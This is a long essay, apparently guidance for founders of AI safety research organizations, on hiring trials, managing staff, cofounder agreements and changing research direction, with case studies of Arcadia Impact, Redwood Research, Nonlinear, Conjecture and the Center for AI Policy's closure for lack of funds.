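The long trial raises the share of suitable people by six percentage points but loses more than two of them. The useful work people do during the four months offsets some of its extra cost, but somebody has to supervise all five. The accuracy figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much a trial of several months adds to one of two days. Even so, a short trial followed by an ordinary job offer with a probation period looks better for most groups, since the new employee has a salary and benefits while both sides find out whether the match is good.

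Founders also have to decide how much weight to give the risk of a bad hire. A commenter under *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who had worked in finance, complained that fear of bad hires slows hiring and favors people the recruiter already knows. The commenter said finance firms accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about unfilled jobs. A bank can absorb a bad hire more easily than a team of six, where the new person is a seventh of the staff and may take up much of a founder's week. Small teams therefore have good reason to test strangers properly, but that doesn't justify preferring friends, whom they will also find hardest to dismiss.

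Before the trials start, the founders should write down the score a candidate needs and who makes the final choice. They should question their judgment if they start rewriting the job to suit a likeable finalist who missed that score. If nobody reaches it, they can advertise again somewhere new. In the example, that means reading another 100 applications and marking another 26 tests, which takes about 43 hours at ten minutes per application and an hour per test.

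## Managing staff and choosing cofounders

In a young research organization, the person managing new hires is usually a founder who raised money for a research idea and may never have supervised anyone. The operations specialist who listed the first-year traps thought that researchers in this position struggle with managing and do less of the work that only they can do.

A researcher can settle many questions alone by running another experiment, but a manager who keeps reopening a question leaves other people waiting. *How to Hire a Team* advises founders to work out before the first interview which parts of their vision are fixed and which they are open to changing. A group might fix the problem, such as detecting hidden triggers in language models, and leave the method open. A new researcher who learns in the third month that the problem was never up for discussion will reasonably feel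 misled.

Staff should still be able to dispute fixed points. *Ingredients for creating disruptive research teams*, a review of what makes research groups productive, emphasizes being able to disagree without losing status. It gives a guess that such teams have fewer than 15 members, but adds that a figure around 100 would not be very surprising. Disagreement is probably easier when staff know who makes the decision, because a junior employee can raise an objection without having to win the argument.

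### A minimal practice for eight people

In the discussion of *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, someone at Forethought, a small nonprofit that studies the transition to very powerful AI, described detailed weekly feedback from managers, weekly comments on unfinished drafts, and feedback from all colleagues at every retreat. The same person wanted to add a monthly round, and warned that people who don't want a fair amount of feedback might not fit in. According to *Lessons from an ambitious alignment program*, the organizer who replaced weekly progress meetings with private calls after a disorganized alignment program uses the calls to find out what each teammate wants to do and what problems they are having. People are more likely to explain in private why an experiment is late.

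Managing staff takes a lot of time. Suppose a manager of seven people spends 45 minutes a week talking to each of them, half an hour reading each one's work, and an hour in a team meeting. That is nearly ten hours, a quarter of a normal week, before any fundraising. The table gives a minimum for a team of this size.

| | Practice | Early sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | One page that names who decides on experiments, research direction, spending and dismissals | The team argues about the same question three weeks in a row |
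| Weekly review | A private call with each person and one team meeting | The manager cancels the calls whenever a grant application is due |
| Longer review | Written feedback in both directions every three months | The feedback surprises someone |
| Poor performance | A specific example within a week, then a goal for the next month | The manager has complained to a cofounder but not to the employee |
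| Leaving | Two months' notice or pay, and help finding the next job | Colleagues find out when an email bounces |
| Complaints | A board member whom staff can contact without going through a founder | New staff can't name that person |

Suppose an engineer keeps delivering experiments late and without a baseline. The manager should describe one such experiment and ask whether the task was unclear or something has changed outside work. They could then agree that the next three experiments will include a baseline, check progress each week, and decide after a month whether the engineer should stay. If the engineer has to leave, that month plus two months' notice costs about $50,000 at $200,000 per person-year. If a founder short of money skips this process, the other six employees will notice how the engineer left, and some will start looking for safer jobs.

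According to an EA Forum commenter, an organization can hire more aggressively when the manager is experienced, knows the work well and is emotionally ready to dismiss someone if that seems best. Many first-time founders know the work well but don't meet the other two conditions, which is a reason to hire slowly even when money is available.

### The Arcadia Impact team

Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, began by supporting effective altruist groups at the city's universities and now also runs LASR Labs, an AI safety research program. In 2026 it built an eight-person alignment team in about four months. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how it did so. Andrew Draganov leads the research, and Erin Robertson was co-director of Arcadia.

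The team began with a grant application. Arcadia already worked with UK AISI and applied to its Alignment Project, promising to hire researchers who would collaborate with the institute's alignment team. Draganov, then a participant in LASR Labs, joined to help with the application and took on more as the work grew. After AISI approved the money, Arcadia began hiring and asked Coefficient Giving to pay for more computing. By June the team had three projects. One tries to describe a model's motivations from its behavior. Another tests debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a judge can spot errors more easily. The third builds tools that automate alignment research.

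Draganov was very pleased with the people he hired, but thought he had wasted a lot of time on leads of varying usefulness. The team paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, then graded the proposals anonymously. Applicants had to explain a gap in current AI safety research, how they would approach it and how they would spread the results. Draganov thought this test and the references alone would have measured research ability about as well. The interviews mainly showed whether someone would fit in. The test cost about $10,000, which is little for a hiring round of seven researchers, but Draganov judged it before the new hires had worked there long enough to show whether he was wrong. He refused to publish the test because future applicants could practice for it, but offered to share it privately with other interviewers.

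He found it similarly hard to tell which networking was worth the time. Funders were useful because they talk to many senior people, so their suggestions gave him a "biased distillation" of those conversations. He also thought a written reference from a senior person greatly helped an application. A commenter suggested that applicants could more easily list everyone they had consulted and what each person thought of the project, with an invitation to contact them.

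Robertson had run LASR Labs for several years and planned the team's culture before the researchers arrived. Draganov and Robertson did not claim the culture was good, because the team had just started and they thought it was not for them to judge. The account appeared on 5 June, and Robertson was leaving at the end of the month to join Coefficient Giving full-time, after working there part-time. A plan for a team's culture is fragile if the person who wrote it leaves within weeks, so someone who is staying needs to take over its meetings and promises.

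The team was still looking for a program manager, a senior generalist to help build and run it, and Draganov was doing that job alongside the research. The operations specialist would probably call this hiring in the wrong order. The authors don't list it among their mistakes, and the team may not have had money for a manager before the grant arrived. But new researchers need the most attention in their first months, and Draganov had two jobs when seven of them were starting.

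Other founders can copy only some of this. Arcadia already had an organization and a partner at AISI, and the authors called hiring seven researchers at once highly unusual. AISI may also be changing as a partner. *Sequent*, which appears to be an early announcement of Resolution, names AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and two members of its Alignment Team as founders, with more of that team's researchers joining them. A group that plans its work around another organization's staff should decide early who will set its direction if those people leave.

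### Work culture at Redwood Research

Redwood's anonymous critics had heard of several employees whom Redwood dismissed, in some cases with little warning, after a personal crisis or a conflict at work made them less productive for a while. Managers sometimes offered unpaid leave, but perhaps not consistently. The critics found it alarming that so many people burned out and that unpaid leave was among the better options for some of them. They knew of at least four people who had left, thought about leaving or turned down work there because of the culture and the lack of diversity, mainly the shortage of women.

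Some complaints concerned Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for several organizations. About ten people described pressure there to conform or defer to others. Between five and ten felt that people in and around the office saw them more as potential romantic partners than as colleagues. The critics admitted that claims about atmosphere are hard to evaluate, that other Bay Area organizations had similar problems, and that AI safety was mostly male before Redwood existed.

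Redwood read a draft and privately disputed one of the critics' central claims, that its leaders didn't see work culture or diversity as a priority. The critics published the objection. On the day of publication, they removed a claim about unwanted flirting after the person who had reported it said it hadn't happened at Constellation. Jacob Steinhardt defended Redwood's choice of research problem in detail but said his silence on other parts implied no view about them. Nate Thomas admitted that growth had strained inexperienced managers, which fits the critics' account of the cause but doesn't confirm any particular dismissal.

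The critics had heard that Redwood was already changing who managed the research team and adopting a norm of two months' notice or feedback before a dismissal. They welcomed both changes and also asked for on-the-job training, help for departing staff, and formal and informal ways to complain. Of all these measures, notice is the easiest for a prospective employee to check, because it should be in the contract.

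According to the critics, some of Redwood's leaders did not see rapid turnover and burnout as significant problems. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years might accept both in exchange for longer hours. Suppose one group works 50 hours a week and its staff last 12 months, while another works 40 hours and its staff last 36. Each departure leaves a job empty for three months, and each newcomer loses two months' worth of work while learning. If every hour is equally productive, each job in the first group produces 83% as much as a job always filled by an experienced person working 40 hours a week, and each job in the second produces 87%. The longer hours produce more only if the first group's staff last more than about 13 and a half months.

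Short timelines therefore don't settle the matter, because the result depends on how long people last, which a manager can observe. The calculation also leaves out the time founders spend recruiting and the harm to people who burn out, who may leave the field. The critics' first argument was simply that people deserve better treatment.

One defense of young AI safety labs, written soon after the assessment, was that nobody has ever succeeded at what they are attempting, so founders have no one to learn from. A reader agreed that this was true of the research but pointed out that labs can learn about healthy work culture, keeping talented staff and good governance from organizations in any field.

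### Unwritten terms at Nonlinear

Nonlinear, which began in 2021 as an incubator and funder for AI safety projects, became the subject of a long public argument in the field over its employment practices. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who worked at Lightcone, published an investigation based largely on the accounts of two former employees who had lived and traveled with the founders while working for them.

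One former Nonlinear employee said the founders had verbally agreed to compensation worth around $75,000 a year. She received $1,000 a month, and Nonlinear covered rent, food and travel. She did not believe this added up to the promised amount, and Pace thought nobody had kept accounts to check. The former employees also described being isolated from friends and family, having little separation between work and private life, and fearing that the founders would damage their careers if they complained. Pace disclosed that he had mostly searched for negative information and had paid each of them $5,000.

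The founders denied the main accusations. They had asked Pace for another week to assemble evidence, and one of them had threatened to sue for libel, but he published anyway. In December they replied with a very long collection of messages, transcripts and commentary. They wrote that the job had always paid living and travel costs plus a monthly stipend, that the employees had known this when they accepted, and that the founders had encouraged them to see friends and family. The reply changed some readers' minds, but others thought it did not refute the most serious complaints.

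Readers never agreed on what the two sides had understood at the time, how much reason the employees had to be frightened, or whether Pace should have waited. His supporters worried that a delay would expose the former employees to pressure, while his critics thought a week's wait was justified to see the other side's documents before damaging an organization's reputation.

When a founder pays an employee partly in kind, the two can honestly disagree about how much she is paid. Suppose the founder gives her $12,000 in cash and spends $60,000 on her rent, meals and flights. The founder is paying $72,000, but if she would have spent only $24,000 on those things herself, the package is worth $36,000 to her. A cash salary avoids the problem because the employee decides where to live. If the group has a good reason to pay in kind, the contract should list the value of each item and what the employee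 receives if she moves out.

When staff live with their employer, the other terms of their contract matter more, because someone who quits may lose a home and a job on the same day. The contract also needs to cover working hours, paid travel home, and somewhere to stay during the notice period. It should name a contact for complaints who is neither a founder nor a founder's close friend, though such a person is hard to find in a community this small.

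### What cofounders should settle first

Founders often write less down for each other than for their first employee. They should start by writing down each founder's role and who decides when they disagree. Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau split the work at Coordinal Research roughly as chief executive and chief technology officer, and owned equal shares. With equal ownership, neither founder can overrule the other, even if the split feels fair. Founders with equal shares can each take final authority over certain matters, or add a third director whom both trust.

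Cofounders of a company have to decide what happens to their shares when one of them leaves. Under the usual arrangement, called vesting, founders earn their shares over four years and get nothing if they leave in the first. A founder allotted half the company who leaves after 18 months then keeps just under 19% of it. Without vesting, that founder keeps the full half, even though whoever stays does all the later work. A nonprofit has no shares, so its founders instead have to decide who sits on the board and who can dismiss whom.

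The founders should also compare their aims in writing. Each could separately describe what the organization will be doing in two years, what would make them give up, and whether they would take investors' money if it meant changing the work. By August 2025, Coordinal's founders were building separate prototypes. Thibodeau worked mostly on extensions to a coding tool, and Mehta on a full system for automated research. This might have been a sensible way to explore, but it might also have been an early sign that they wanted different companies.

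Exit terms should cover notice, the code, the name, the remaining money and what each person may say publicly. When Mehta and a cofounder split in October, winding down their equal partnership cleanly took time and care. Mehta started working with another cofounder in November. They spent a lot of time checking that they agreed before deciding to go forward, but Mehta ended the partnership in late January. Both separations were amicable, which Mehta credited partly to the community's norms. Mehta showed both former cofounders the account before publishing it and chose not to explain either split, so outsiders can't judge whether better terms would have kept either partnership together.

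### Whether to have a cofounder at all

Mehta went through three cofounder partnerships in about a year. The first, a match at the Catalyze incubator, ended in January 2025. Mehta thought the later two should have ended sooner, or that it might have been better to go solo from the start. Mehta also came to think that the advice to find a cofounder is partly a hedge for funders and investors. Since most startups fail anyway, founders who follow it spend a lot of time with people who won't work out.

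Funders have good reason to prefer teams, because a project with two founders can survive one of them leaving or falling ill. Mehta, working alone, did three people's jobs while fundraising. The founder of Formation Research got advice from unofficial trustees instead of a cofounder. Trustees who meet every quarter can improve a founder's decisions, but they don't do the work, and *I started an AI safety research org* describes an organization that was still recruiting its founding team after about a year and a half.

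There is little evidence that teams do better. An EA Forum commenter put the share of at least moderately successful charities from Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that matches cofounders, at about 65%. But the incubator also selects its participants, trains them, researches the ideas and helps them raise money, any of which could explain the figure. *Patterns of successful AI research labs*, an opinion piece by the blogger vorushin, recommends starting with three to seven people who work well together and adding others slowly. Resolution followed only the first part of this advice. Its apparent forerunner had seven founders, most of whom came from two existing teams, so they had seen one another work before they committed. But the organization grew to almost 30 staff in its first couple of months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

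Founders also disagree about what kind of partner a researcher needs. *AI safety undervalues founders*, by someone who helped build MATS and disclosed an interest in the question, argues that research jobs bring more status, pay and access to good offices than founding does, which would leave few people who want to run an organization. A commenter replied that the best organizations in the field came from people who wrote a lot and had their own understanding of the problem, and that MATS was harder to steer because almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher. The author agreed that founders of research organizations should often lead papers, but didn't think every organization in the field needed a researcher in charge.

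The commenter seems right that a group whose product is research should have at least one founder who can tell good results from bad. It can add people with other skills later. Astral Codex Ten reported that Resolution was still looking for a chief operating officer or "operational co-founder" after raising its $160 million. The new person would help decide whom to hire and how to divide money between research bets. Few groups can attract someone like that so late, but a smaller one can hire a part-time operations lead and discuss the title after a year.

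Founders who do want a partner can test the match with a short project. Suppose two in three quick matches are bad and people usually take eight months to admit it. Three matches would then lead to 16 months in bad partnerships. If each pair first spent six weeks on a real project, with a date for deciding whether to continue, and this exposed one of the two bad matches, the total would fall to nine and a half months. The project should include a task neither person enjoys, such as preparing a budget, and a decision they disagree on, because brainstorming together doesn't test much.

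A funder can help by asking what a cofounder would add, instead of just asking a founder to find one. Coefficient Giving turned Coordinal down for having too little research experience. A cofounder with a strong research record might have answered that objection, but someone Mehta had recruited only because solo founders look risky would not have.

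## Changing direction because of evidence or because of money

A researcher who joins a young organization for its research direction may be working on something else a year later. The founders may have changed course because an experiment failed, nobody would fund the old work, or somebody offered to fund different work. Several of these can happen within a few months, and the founders may not be sure which one caused the change.

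Changing direction for money isn't always a mistake. But founders who mistake a financial reason for a scientific one will conclude that their old idea was bad when it had only run out of buyers, and they may then discourage others from trying it.

### Questions to ask about a pivot

Four questions help determine whether an organization is changing direction because of evidence or because of money. Staff and donors can ask the founders these questions, and founders can ask themselves before announcing a change.

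| Question | Answer that suggests evidence | Answer that suggests money |
|---|---|---|
| What result came before the change? | A test that the group had planned gave a clear answer | A funder said no, or opened a program for something else |
| Would the group have made the change with two years of secure funding? | Yes | No, or it would have kept the old work going alongside the new |
| Who asked for it? | The researchers, or an outsider who had read their results | An investor, a customer or a grantmaker |
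| What happened to work already under way? | The group wrote up what it had learned | The work stopped halfway and nobody wrote it up |

A disappointing result shortly before a change of direction may not have caused it, because any research group can find such a result to cite. Suppose a method fails on large models in March and again in September, and the founders drop it in October, a week after their main funder turns them down. They learned nothing from the September failure that they hadn't learned in March, so it probably doesn't explain why they stopped in October.

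The most useful test is to ask whether the founders would have changed direction if their funding had been secure, but it is also the easiest for them to answer in their own favor afterwards. They can get a more honest answer by ranking their possible research directions before they start raising money, as if the money were certain, and keeping the list. If they later choose the fourth item, they know roughly how far funding has moved them from their original priorities.

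How a group treats unfinished work is weak evidence of why it changed direction unless other evidence agrees, since a team that has just learned its method doesn't work has little reason to finish the last experiment. Redwood Research dropped interpretability in December 2022 after its own tests of published explanations went badly. It had lost the FTX money a month earlier, but it still had a large grant from Coefficient Giving, and its leaders attributed the change entirely to the research. Conjecture's changes are harder to classify.

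### Conjecture's first eight months

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London. Its critics say it had a team of four in late 2021, but Conjecture dates its start to March 2022, when it had three founders and five employees. According to *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, most of them came from EleutherAI, a research community that had built and released open language models. Conjecture's investors included Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX.

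Conjecture started several lines of research at once. On 23 November 2022, it published its assessment of each one and of the Refine incubator.

| Line of work | Main output | Conjecture's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A paper proposing that the basic units of a neural network are geometric regions called polytopes, not single neurons | A new perspective with almost no practical use so far; the team spent too long polishing it |
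| Conceptual alignment | A popular essay, "Simulators", on how to think about models like GPT | Probably helpful to many readers, but not to experienced researchers; months of work for one main output |
| Epistemology | Posts on why alignment is hard and needs many approaches | Mostly described the hard part of the problem without making it smaller |
| Engineering | Software for running and studying large language models | Comparable to that of many large labs, but only a means to research |
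| Secrecy | Binding rules for staff on findings that could be dangerous if published | Many people praised the rules, but no other organization publicly adopted similar ones |

The founders concluded that "most of our efforts to date have not made meaningful progress" on alignment. They judged the work strictly, by whether it had made a catastrophe less likely.

They also described how fundraising had affected the research before they changed direction. They had concentrated on the established funders of alignment work, which took much longer than they expected and used up senior staff's time. For a few months they had shaped their research to make it easy for those funders to understand, which slowed it down. If "a few" means three, that is more than a third of the period. They had overestimated how much polishing the research this way would help them raise money, and had also wanted to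 avoid embarrassment.

### What Conjecture changed, and why

The same text announced several changes, and the founders' reasons for them differ.

Conjecture changed its working method because of evidence, replacing long investigations with short cycles. It reported that its interpretability team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six. A commenter who followed the company understood that it started a new research sprint about every two weeks, wrote up the results and moved on if they weren't promising enough. Alex Flint, who saw alignment research as a long slog, asked how the company chose what to do in each sprint. Sprints can show that a quick idea fails, but they will make an idea that needs a year of thought look like a failure.

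The founders said they narrowed their research because their funding was limited. They still believed that a larger portfolio of bets gave the best chance of success, but they decided to concentrate on a single agenda that would connect interpretability, the study of language models, epistemology and research tools.

The company also started a product team for financial reasons. Its founders didn't think alignment funders could support ambitious growth, and wrote that in hindsight it would have been prudent to build products earlier and raise more from venture capitalists. They were setting up a separate brand, Lemma Labs, to produce quick demonstrations and see which ones outside testers liked. The product work was supposed to use the company's software without taking resources from research. The founders also promised not to build models more advanced than the best existing ones for a product.

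FTX had filed for bankruptcy 12 days earlier. The founders wrote that money for alignment had been tight even before "recent events", so the collapse doesn't seem to have been their only reason. The critics later reported that Conjecture had tried and failed to raise a round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, which pushed the company toward venture capital. This fits the founders' account fairly well.

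The last change was a new interest in coordination, meaning efforts to get AI researchers and companies to work together on safety. The founders had first dismissed this as unrealistic. They changed their minds because other alignment groups were more willing to cooperate than expected, and because many machine learning researchers had never heard a strong technical argument for alignment. This is evidence, although it consists of impressions from conversations rather than results of a planned test.

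### What readers thought of the product plan

Ben Pace, replying to Conjecture, wrote that selling products might be "the beginning of the end". He didn't want safety groups to add to the excitement about AI or prove how profitable it could be. He also guessed that becoming clearly profitable would take three to five years of concentrated effort, during which the company would lose its focus on alignment. By that estimate, founders who expect dangerous AI within five years would spend most of the remaining time building a business.

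Pace thought a product could be acceptable if it served a small market that the company could dominate, didn't advertise itself as machine learning, and brought in only the money needed. Few investors would be excited by such a product. He admitted that he didn't know what he would do in the founders' place if wealthy donors wouldn't fund them. He also thought the team was much more competent and focused on alignment than he had expected.

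Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, saw both fixable mistakes and deeper difficulties in the founders' account. He strongly supported their plan to publish short, unpolished experiments. He and Pace disagreed about coordination. Pace thought Conjecture had tried too hard to make everyone comfortable, and that people should say openly if they believe someone's work might end civilization. Nanda replied that he couldn't judge Conjecture's own efforts, but that complete frankness can destroy cooperation that would benefit both sides.

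Within seven months Conjecture had become much franker. By June 2023 its leaders were accusing OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic of building superintelligence because they wanted to, and were calling for a ban. They also thought OpenAI should not have released GPT-4 that March. Leahy had signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training more powerful models. He later spoke at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and worked with ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for governments to prevent superintelligence.

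Money seems an unlikely explanation for Conjecture's change of direction. Investors in an AI startup have little reason to ask its chief executive to campaign for a halt, and the position strained relations with some people who advise alignment funders. The release of GPT-4 is a more plausible cause, though Conjecture did not explain the shift step by step.

### Cognitive emulation and its products

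Conjecture's new research agenda was cognitive emulation. The aim was to build AI systems with clear limits that solve problems in steps resembling human reasoning, so that people can follow and check each step.

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* contrasts two ways of building AI. On the "default" path, which Conjecture considers risky, a developer trains one very general model, makes it more powerful by letting it act as an agent, and gives it open access to tools. Under cognitive emulation, the developer trains models for specific, predictable tasks and assembles a system from components, using language models sparingly. To process insurance claims, for example, a company on the default path would hand each claim to a general agent. With cognitive emulation, one component might extract the dates, ordinary software would check them against the policy, and another component would draft a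 letter that a person could compare with the earlier steps.

Businesses had clear reasons why they might pay for cognitive emulation, so Conjecture's research direction and its product began to merge. The first product, in early 2023, was Verbalize, a transcription tool with no obvious connection to alignment. By late 2024, according to Conjecture's *Applications*, a team was turning research into tools and installing them at large companies. In 2025 the company was looking for partners for a programming system that it called the foundation of cognitive emulation. Conjecture's *Tactics* advertised that users could review every step of the process. Its *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and a Humanist Future of AI* urged people to treat AI systems, and the workflows they build with them, as software that needs developing, testing and maintaining.

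In 2022 Conjecture's product team was supposed to leave the research alone, but by 2025 the research was built on the product. Conjecture may have found a safety method that customers also wanted, as a for-profit safety company hopes to, or it may have needed customers and come to describe what it could sell them as safety research. To tell which, an outsider would need to know whether the company ever rejected a profitable feature because it made the system harder to check.

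Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was drawing to a close and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a second-hand summary, adds that he described the company as having ended after a product pivot, but this doesn't establish that the pivot caused the end. In August 2026 Conjecture's website still presented cognitive emulation as the safer path.

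### The 2023 critique and the reply

In June 2023, a few months after Conjecture moved to cognitive emulation, Omega's *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* judged that the company's combined public output would at best meet the standard of a workshop paper, which is lower than that of a conference paper. Omega blamed this partly on the team's inexperience. It also couldn't evaluate the new agenda, because Conjecture was withholding details under its secrecy rules.

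The critics thought Conjecture had grown too fast to change course easily. It had gone from four people to at least 22 before it had promising results, and they expected it to need major pivots within a few years. They argued that in a larger group, managers have less time and people defend their own projects. Conjecture did pivot, and many of its interpretability researchers left afterwards, including Lee Sharkey, the lead author of its work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating the concepts that a neural network mixes together.

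The critics' main worry about money was Conjecture's investors, who owned about a third of the company and, as far as the critics knew, mostly had little interest in alignment. Conjecture might launch a successful product, they argued, and a competitor might copy it using a more powerful model. To keep up, Conjecture would have to either train a more powerful model of its own, which would speed up the AI race, or pay a leading AI company for access to one. The critics estimated that a third of the staff were already working on products, and they thought one of these, Verbalize, was no more powerful than free alternatives.

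They suggested changing the company's charter so that once its valuation passed a certain threshold, the founders' votes would transfer to an independent board, while the founders kept their financial stake. The board could refuse a profitable pivot, but only if its members understood the research well enough to recognize a bad one.

Conjecture's leaders declined to answer the assessment point by point. They called it a hit piece and said it criticized outdated strategies and ignored the current one. They agreed that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so in public. They wrote that their strategy was open to debate and that they had changed it before. They thought disagreements about strategy were turning into attacks on their reputation, and repeated a standing offer to debate anyone publicly.

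Conjecture argued that its critics were wrong to blame investors. It said the leading companies were building superintelligence because that had always been their aim, whatever the market demanded. This may be true, but it doesn't answer the worry about Conjecture, which had a different aim and needed money to pursue it. The critics replied that they couldn't discuss Conjecture's current direction because so little about it was public. The first version of their critique advised people against working at Conjecture, but they later softened this to recommending most other AI safety organizations ahead of it.

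Readers disagreed about what Conjecture had told its investors. The critics had heard from several confidential sources that it pitched a more product-focused vision to investors than to effective altruist funders. But a commenter had heard from current and former staff that Leahy was very direct about wanting to reduce the risk of extinction, and believed the investors understood what they were investing in. The critics replied that they had accused him only of giving the impression that products came first, not of hiding his concern about extinction. Another reader thought it reasonable to assume that investors want profits until someone shows otherwise. Founders can prevent such disputes by sending every funder the same two-page plan, including how they would divide staff between research and products.

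Other commenters defended the growth. One thought it made sense for a company that wanted to stay slightly behind the most advanced models, because that takes many engineers. Someone else doubted that cognitive emulation had progressed far enough for that, and worried that fast hiring would weaken security. Another commenter wanted Conjecture to have even more staff and money, expecting the leading companies to end up with powerful AI that they couldn't trust and to look for a way to break it into smaller, more trustworthy pieces.

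A former colleague from EleutherAI, who considers Leahy a friend, rejected the attacks on his character but shared some of the frustration with the research, saying that only a few posts had reached the quality they expected. The colleague also suggested that outside experts review cognitive emulation, since the company seemed to be trying to do cognitive science alone. A reviewer could also have told readers whether a research result was behind the pivot, without revealing the result.

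### How investors and donors pull research

Conjecture experienced pressure from both kinds of funder within a year. It first adapted its research to philanthropists and then built products for customers.

Investors push companies toward products they can sell soon, which in AI safety often means security products. Coordinal's founders learned at their accelerator that investors mostly wanted these. Some security products are useful for safety, such as a tool that detects tampering with a model. But customers decide which threats matter, and a bank will pay to stop this year's fraud before it pays to prevent a possible future catastrophe.

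The financial pressure to change direction grows with the payroll. Suppose a company the size of Conjecture in 2023 has 22 people who each cost $200,000 a year, and each person working on products brings in $300,000. The company covers its costs only if about 15 people, two-thirds of the staff, work on products. If only seven do, each has to bring in about $630,000. The founders can keep most people on research only with an unusually profitable product or a steady supply of new investment.

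Donors influence a nonprofit's direction less openly. They seldom tell it to change its research, but its founders guess what a grantmaker likes, adjust the application to match, and then have to do the work they described. Because Coefficient Giving is so much larger than other donors, many groups are guessing the preferences of the same few people.

Suppose founders are choosing between two research directions. They think an unusual one has a 20% chance of getting funded and, if funded, a 10% chance of an important result. A familiar one has a 60% chance of getting funded and, if funded, a 5% chance of an important result. The overall chance of an important result is then 2% for the unusual direction and 3% for the familiar one, so founders who care only about results should choose the familiar one unless they can raise the unusual one's chance of funding above 30%.

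If ten groups reason this way, they will all choose the familiar direction over the unusual one. By the time the tenth joins, the others may already have taken much of the useful work. If the tenth adds only a third as much as the first, its overall chance falls to 1%, half what it would have been in the unusual direction. Founders can correct for this by asking a funder how many similar groups it supports, but the funder can correct for it more easily because it sees all the applications.

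A group can usually notice when it is bending its research to suit a donor. Its application describes a project that nobody mentions in the weekly meetings, or its researchers choose an experiment because the graph will be easy to explain. Conjecture's founders noticed they were doing this after a few months. They might have noticed sooner if they had asked a researcher who wasn't involved in fundraising to read each application and mark anything the team wouldn't otherwise do.

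### The case for changing direction

Refusing to change direction can waste more than changing for a bad reason. Suppose a group has enough money for one more year, and its latest results have cut its chance of success to 5%. A new direction would have a 15% chance if the group could spend the full year on it, but switching takes three months. If the chance is proportional to the time spent, the new direction has about an 11% chance in the remaining nine months. Switching is better as long as it takes less than eight months.

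Even Conjecture's harshest critics didn't object to it changing direction, and they wanted the company to stay small enough to do so. The commenter who defended its early record credited the founders with responding to weak results by working in faster cycles. Changing direction too often wastes time, though, since a group that pivots every six months and loses three months each time loses half its working time.

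Payment can also be evidence. If a developer pays for a program and runs it every week, the founders have stronger evidence that somebody wants it than any interview could give. But the payment doesn't show that the program makes a catastrophe less likely. Conjecture could have sold Verbalize to thousands of people without learning anything about alignment.

A funder's refusal is also evidence, though weaker than it feels. Suppose founders think their direction has a 30% chance of being good, and a competent funder supports 50% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. One refusal should lower the founders' estimate to about 21%. Three independent refusals should lower it to about 9%, which is a good reason to reconsider. If the second and third funders just copied the first one's decision, the estimate should stay at 21%.

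The reason for a refusal matters even more. A refusal is not evidence about the research if it comes from a fund that rejects every for-profit company or a donor worried about reputation. A reviewer who explains why two earlier groups failed with the same method gives the founders something to check. Founders should ask each funder whether it would have supported a different team with the same idea, and whether it would have supported the same team with a different idea. Funders often won't answer, but a short reply can save months of guessing.

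Founders who pivot for money can still keep the old research going with little extra work. They can publish the unfinished experiments, release the code and let a departing researcher take the project along. Conjecture's founders had come to believe that a lot of the field's knowledge was in short, unpublished experiments. Some independent researchers who read the company's preliminary posts on sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, switched to the topic and could continue with it after the company had moved on.

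## Closing an organization and stating why

Some founders can't find a better direction, or can't pay for one, and have to decide whether to close. The Center for AI Policy stopped work in 2025 because it ran out of money, although its staff still believed in its work. The AISafety.com startup stopped in 2023 because its founder no longer expected the plan to work. People from both published long accounts, so outsiders can compare the reasons they gave with what happened.

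### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy opened in June 2023 to persuade Congress to pass strict safety laws for the most advanced AI systems. It was a 501(c)(4), so it could lobby without the limits that apply to charities. Its first team was four volunteers with no political experience. The center made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the original team left soon afterward. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had joined to run its legislative work, became executive director. According to Green-Lowe, the center had about six full-time staff on average and reached ten only in January 2025.

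Its main product was a complete draft law that congressional offices could adapt. The draft would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to hire private auditors, and a small government office could block a release if it found the audit inadequate. It would also make developers liable for disasters and give the government emergency powers. The center published the draft in April 2024 and revised it a year later to rely more on auditors and less on officials, in order to appeal more to Republicans.

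The center's staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers in less than two years. Two lobbyists covered 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Three offices accepted the center's edits to their draft bills. The edits gave a safety office more power, protected the financial independence of safety officials, and assigned new powers to agencies that could use them well. None of the bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He did not name the offices, because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered.

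The center also endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to help sellers of synthetic DNA check who their customers were. In February 2025 it brought student teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate risks from AI. This work shows that some offices took the center seriously. Tristan Williams (2025), a former research fellow there, wrote in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* that "we don't really know" whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

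### How the money ran out

In 2024 several donors wrote the center six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to find and recruit each new employee and one hour to raise a year's salary for them, so he concluded that the center was short of candidates, not money. But donors who decide that quickly know little about the organization and may stop funding it just as suddenly.

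By May 2025 the center had about $150,000 and was spending $133,000 a month. Green-Lowe then appealed to the public, writing that the center would shut down unless it received more money within 30 days. Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund, the donor adviser Longview and five other possible donors had declined, and he said none had given him a specific criticism. He still hoped for money from five more sources, but the earliest answer would come in June, and any money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably arrive in September or October.

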